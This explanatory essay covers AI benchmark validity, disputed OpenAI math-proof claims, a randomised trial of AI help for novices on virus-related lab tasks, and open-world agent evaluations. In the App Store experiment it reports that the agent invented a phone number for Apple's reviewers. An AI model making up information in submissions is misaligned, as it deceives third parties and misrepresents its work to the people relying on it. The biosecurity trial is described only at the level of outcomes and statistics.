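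Readability is a separate problem, because even a correct proof may give other mathematicians little to build on if no specialist can follow it. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that one mathematician called some of the texts AI slop, while another thought the papers he had seen did a better job of citing earlier work than before. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data.

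Some coverage overstated how much outside checking the results had received. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that an advisory group of mathematicians consulted by OpenAI had confirmed them. International Business Times reports that the group hadn't endorsed the results, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) says that the group called the release the start of a process. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but it didn't publish the prompts. Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until other people can use the model.

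Even a Lean proof can leave doubts about the paper that comes with it. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and presented it in both a paper and a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the two and found that they didn't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, in which case the machine check doesn't verify the one in the paper.

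Outsiders can check even less of a claim that OpenAI made on 26 October. The company said its model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it.

### Whether Astra is AGI

The launch post never mentions AGI, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached it, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and thought that people might eventually see the model as the arrival of AGI.

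A claim of AGI is hard to test when each listener can choose the definition. ARC Prize defines AGI more strictly, as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation writes of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and says it made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The games can show that a model lacks an ability people have, as they did with Sol, but not that it has all the others.

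Astra also falls short of ARC Prize's expectations for AGI on the games themselves. The foundation thinks an AGI should solve them with the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. People who consider that harness unfair will give that result little weight, so the argument about AGI is partly the same argument about memory settings. ARC Prize is now working out how its next benchmark could evaluate open-ended innovation, which has no fixed goal for a program to check.

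## Two checks on what a score means: a review of 445 benchmarks and a laboratory trial

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on a set of games left people arguing about whether it was AGI. Psychologists had faced a similar problem in interpreting scores decades earlier, with tests of traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and AI researchers borrowed the idea of construct validity from them. One way to check a benchmark's construct validity is to examine how its creators built it. Another is to have people use the AI for real work and see whether a high-scoring model helps them.

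### How researchers build benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined 445 benchmarks for language models. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, dated 2018 to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cut these to 522. A team of 29 experts then rejected 77 and answered 21 questions about each of the rest, covering the ability the benchmark was supposed to test, the tasks, the scoring, and the claims its creators made.

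Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability they claimed to test. But 47.8% of those definitions covered contested ideas such as "harmlessness", which researchers define in many ways. That leaves about 41% of the benchmarks with a definition that most researchers would accept.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their tasks from datasets that happened to be available. Tasks chosen for convenience can have peculiarities that are easy to miss. For example, the AIME mathematics competition doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high AIME score is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle awkward numbers.

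Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Suppose one model answers 70% of 200 questions correctly and another answers 74%. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, so a 4-point lead could easily be due to chance. A reader who sees only the two percentages would probably conclude that the second model is better.

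The review's answers are only moderately reliable. Two people reviewed 46 of the papers, and their average agreement was equivalent to matching on about 76% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would match on 50%. The review also covers only conference papers, so it leaves out tests that companies publish themselves, such as GDPval.

### Content, predictive and ecological validity

A driving test can fail to measure driving ability in several ways. If it covers road signs but not parking, it has low content validity, because it misses part of the ability. If people who pass later have as many accidents as people who fail, it has low predictive validity. If examiners hold it in an empty car park, it has low ecological validity, because the conditions don't resemble those on a real road.

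AI benchmarks have the same problems. The tests in SWE-bench Verified don't measure whether code is readable, which is a gap in content validity. GDPval has weaker ecological validity because its requests contain all the context, which is rare in real jobs. METR's maintainer study checked predictive validity and found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

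A test can predict how well a person will do real work even if it looks nothing like that work. Someone who can answer graduate-level chemistry questions has usually picked up a lot of other useful knowledge, but an AI model may have learned to answer the questions without that other knowledge.

In an Epoch AI podcast, the engineer Tom Adamczewski says that in 2020 he would have expected AI that scored 50% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to affect the economy and society much more than it did. His colleague Greg Burnham thinks a high GPQA score does predict that a model can answer similar questions, and that people expected too much from benchmarks.

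### From mathematics questions to "reasoning"

Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of the reviewed benchmarks. Bean and colleagues illustrate their eight recommendations by applying them to GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems that its creators described as useful for probing "informal reasoning ability".

In a problem of this kind, Ana might buy three boxes of 12 pencils and give away 10, and the task is to find how many she has left. The grader checks only whether the final answer is 26.

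| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | Its creators name reasoning and reading comprehension, but don't measure them separately |
| Measure only that ability | Arithmetic slips can lower the score, so the creators gave their own model a calculator |
| Choose representative tasks | Writers started from varied prompts and people checked the problems, but reworded versions would make the test more robust |
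| Explain any reuse of older tests | The problems were new |
| Prepare for contamination | It needs a set of private problems, and models do much worse on new problems of the same kind |
| Compare models statistically | The set is large, and the creators report variation over several runs |
| Analyse the errors | The creators didn't, though other researchers did later |
| Justify the test | The creators compare it with older mathematics sets, but should say more about how it relates to logical reasoning in general |

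Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. A claim that a high-scoring model "can reason" needs much more support. Reasoning also includes tasks that GSM8K doesn't test, such as weighing conflicting accounts of an accident or spotting a missing assumption in a contract. GSM8K problems have one right answer and normally supply the numbers needed to find it.

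Evidence of predictive validity could partly make up for this. Researchers would have to show that models with higher GSM8K scores also do better on contracts and accident reports, and that general knowledge doesn't explain the link. Experiments with small open models give some reason to doubt that such a link exists, since training on mathematics made one of them worse at legal, medical and financial questions.

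A wrong answer can be just as hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) mentions a GSM8K problem that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got wrong in May 2026. The problem is something of a trick question that people also get wrong, so the mistake is weak evidence that the model can't reason.

### A trial with 153 novices

A checklist can show that a claim goes beyond its evidence, but someone still has to collect the missing evidence. AI models, for example, had done very well on biology questions, which raised the concern that they could help beginners learn laboratory skills with dangerous uses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helped beginners in an actual laboratory.

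Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. They had up to 39 sessions of four hours each. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The people who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

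The main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal, so the difference is not evidence that AI hindered people.

Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for much higher success rates than it found: 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without. The researchers calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

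Some other outcomes looked better for AI. On a cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would arise by chance about one time in 17. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier.

Across four of the tasks, the researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who fails an early step can't complete the later ones. A small lead on an early step can therefore carry over to many later ones.

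The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered the main outcome before the trial began, which made it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards.

### What the interval permits

Because so few people completed the core tasks, the researchers later combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, the true ratio has a 95% probability of being in that range.

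If 20% of beginners succeed at a task using only the internet, the estimate implies that about 28% would succeed with AI, with an interval from about 15% to 52%. AI could therefore have lowered their success rate somewhat, made no difference, or more than doubled it. Under the statistical model, the probability that AI helped is 85.5%.

The trial is therefore better read as evidence against a very large average effect than as evidence that AI gave no help, so "no significant difference" could mislead readers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey in which forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A fivefold uplift is far outside the interval for the models in this trial.

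But the interval describes an average over beginners and tasks, so it doesn't rule out a larger benefit for an unusually capable person or someone with more practice using AI. The trial also left out getting the materials, setting up a laboratory, and combining the separate tasks into one project, so it can't show whether either group could have completed the whole project.

### Why the questions had looked more alarming

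Participants in the trial could use OpenAI's o3. According to one of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), o3 had done better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Beginners also gain much more from AI on questions and computer tasks than in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were roughly four times as accurate as those without it on eight sets of such tasks. It had only 57 participants and used different tasks from the laboratory trial, so the two ratios aren't strictly comparable. The difference still makes sense, because a model's reply to a test question can be the finished answer, while in a laboratory the person has to recognise good advice and carry it out.

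Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write biology benchmark questions in technical terms that beginners wouldn't know to use. Beginners may also fail to notice when an answer is wrong. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

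Some participants may have used AI badly. 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to it. But people who used AI more didn't do better on the cell-growing task, so more use alone probably wouldn't have been enough.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026), an analysis of the trial's transcripts, found that the models also frequently gave incorrect advice. This weakens the explanation that beginners failed only because they lacked practical skill. It also makes the trial a poor guide to newer models, because 2026 models gave more accurate advice.

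Most of the trial took place before GPT-5 was released. Participants got access to it on 7 August, 15 days before the end, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week. Better advice might not help someone who can't carry it out, so nobody can infer the success rate with 2026 models from how accurately those models answer questions. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst-case risk from leading models.

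OpenAI has since tried to make the questions more realistic. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 tasks in which models interpret raw data from routine experiments. The company thinks tests built around images from published papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. The new tasks could improve ecological validity, but they don't measure what a beginner does with a model's help.

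### Cost, delay and what each check can rule out

Reviewing a benchmark's design takes far less work than running a trial. Bean and colleagues' 29 reviewers covered 445 benchmarks, or about 15 each. In the laboratory trial, participants attended 37 sessions on average, for more than 22,000 hours in total. At an assumed $20 an hour, their pay would come to about $450,000, before equipment, staff or analysis.

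The trial's results also came out six months after the last session, and by then AI developers had released stronger models. METR's randomised trial with software developers became outdated in the same way. Researchers can review a benchmark's design on the day it comes out, and the review stays relevant for as long as people use the benchmark.

But a design review can only show that a score doesn't justify a conclusion. If it shows that a GSM8K score is insufficient evidence of general reasoning, the model may still be capable of it. The trial could rule out a large average benefit for these beginners with these models, even though the models did well on questions. It couldn't rule out such a benefit for later models or more skilled users.

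Cheap tests can still help researchers decide when to repeat an expensive trial. If models used to give beginners wrong advice and now give mostly correct advice, a reassuring result from an old trial deserves less weight, and a new trial is more likely to be worth its cost.

### Giving up one condition of the classic benchmark

In its May 2026 article, Epoch AI describes the classic reasoning benchmark as a set of text-only tasks that are easy to grade, take experts no more than several hours, and are still too hard for AI to do as well as experts. It considers this recipe obsolete because models have become too good at such tasks. Its proposal is to give up at least one condition:

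- **Text only.** Epoch's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA kit and asked models to find the step in the manual where each part first appears. The best models scored around 40%, and a person can probably do it in well under half an hour.
- **Short tasks.** A model could play a long series of card games, so that the test shows whether it learns from earlier games. Very large software projects are another option.
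- **Easy grading.** Evaluators could submit AI work to contests and journals that already judge human work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions.
- **Experts still better.** Models could work on unsolved mathematics problems, or try to make a program run faster than anyone has managed, with no fixed maximum score.

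Each choice makes a benchmark slower and more expensive to build. Some also bring back problems that the older method avoided. For example, a short-story contest measures the taste of its judges, and an unsolved problem has no human success rate to compare with. The IKEA test is still graded automatically and took one team only a short time to make, but models may soon learn to pass it.

Making tasks longer doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will last either. Adamczewski built one called MirrorCode, in which a model has to recreate an existing program from its documentation and can run the original but not see its code. On the Epoch AI podcast, he says models had mastered many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. One of these was a program of about 16,000 lines, which he guesses would take an engineer without AI several weeks to recreate. MirrorCode's tasks are long but precisely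 specified, so a model can keep checking its work against the original.

Burnham thinks a benchmark is useful even if models master it on release, because it shows what they can do. He recommends trying a few sample tasks by hand before spending months on a full set.

### What ten points are worth

Even a valid benchmark may not show how much a model has improved. Lizka (2026) argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that most scores lack natural units, because a benchmark's designers choose how many tasks of each kind to include.

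Suppose an older model can do only easy tasks and a newer one can do easy and medium tasks. On a benchmark with 20 easy, 60 medium and 20 hard tasks, the score rises from 20% to 80%. On another with 60 easy, 20 medium and 20 hard tasks, it rises from 60% to 80%. The gain in percentage points is three times as large on the first benchmark, even though the models are the same.

Lizka gives the example of FrontierMath, whose original set had 300 problems. A 20-percentage-point jump means the model solved 60 more. Someone has to look at the problems to find out whether the model became much better at mathematics or learned one skill that 60 similar problems needed.

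According to Lizka, such scores can still roughly rank models and track milestones, but they can't support claims that AI is halfway to some goal or that progress is speeding up. Combining many benchmarks may not help much, because benchmark designers tend to favour the same kinds of tasks.

Lizka has more confidence in measures that estimate a real quantity, such as an AI agent's profits, METR's time horizons, or how much faster people work with AI. The laboratory trial provides such a measure, since "1.42 times as likely to succeed" has a meaning outside the test. However, the interval around that estimate was very wide. A benchmark can give a precise number, but its practical meaning can be unclear.

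*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* also rejects time horizons as a measure of ability. The horizon more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. If ability rose in proportion, that step would be bigger than all previous AI progress, which few people would accept. Each extra hour doesn't necessarily add the same amount of ability, even though an hour is a real unit of working time.

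The essay makes a similar point about Elo ratings. A rating difference gives one model's chance of beating another, but a model that nearly always wins on coding problems isn't necessarily a thousand times better at coding. Someone deciding whether to buy the newer model may find it more useful to compare samples of both models' work, as Lizka suggests.

### One long task at a time

Some researchers now study a single long task closely instead of using large sets of tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open-world evaluation" for long, messy tasks, usually in real settings, on which researchers judge the agent mainly by reading records of what it did. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a puzzle websites use to block bots.

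For their first experiment, they asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. The programming was easy. They wanted to know whether the agent could handle the forms, the privacy policy and Apple's review.

The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it 10 days later. The agent needed one avoidable intervention because it forgot where to find its login details. Kapoor and colleagues report in an essay version of the paper that it also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, and that the finished app had a sound switch that didn't work. A pass-or-fail score would have shown only that Apple accepted the app.

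The researchers told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it because spammers might soon use agents to submit apps in large numbers. One success is enough to support such a warning, since it shows that the task is possible. But it is weak evidence of reliability, because an agent with a 10% success rate could still succeed on its first try.

The main objection is that such evaluations are hard to repeat. Apple can change its review process, and an agent tested next year might find a description of this experiment online. Two groups may also give an agent different amounts of help. Kapoor and colleagues accept these limits and say that open-world evaluations can't cleanly rank models, because one agent's results may vary more between attempts than they differ from another agent's.

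Their recommendations include stating in advance what the test is meant to measure, recording every intervention, and publishing the agent's records. Unclear goals made it harder to judge the C compiler that Claude wrote in an Anthropic experiment, which cost about $20,000. The compiler was impressive evidence that agents could work productively for a long time, but people who judged it as software to use found basic faults.

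Repeating a test can cost less than the first run did. The app experiment cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went to building and submitting the app. The rest went to checking every five minutes whether Apple had finished its review. An agent that checked once a day could make 20 attempts for little more than $500 plus the setup, if Apple were willing to review 20 test apps.
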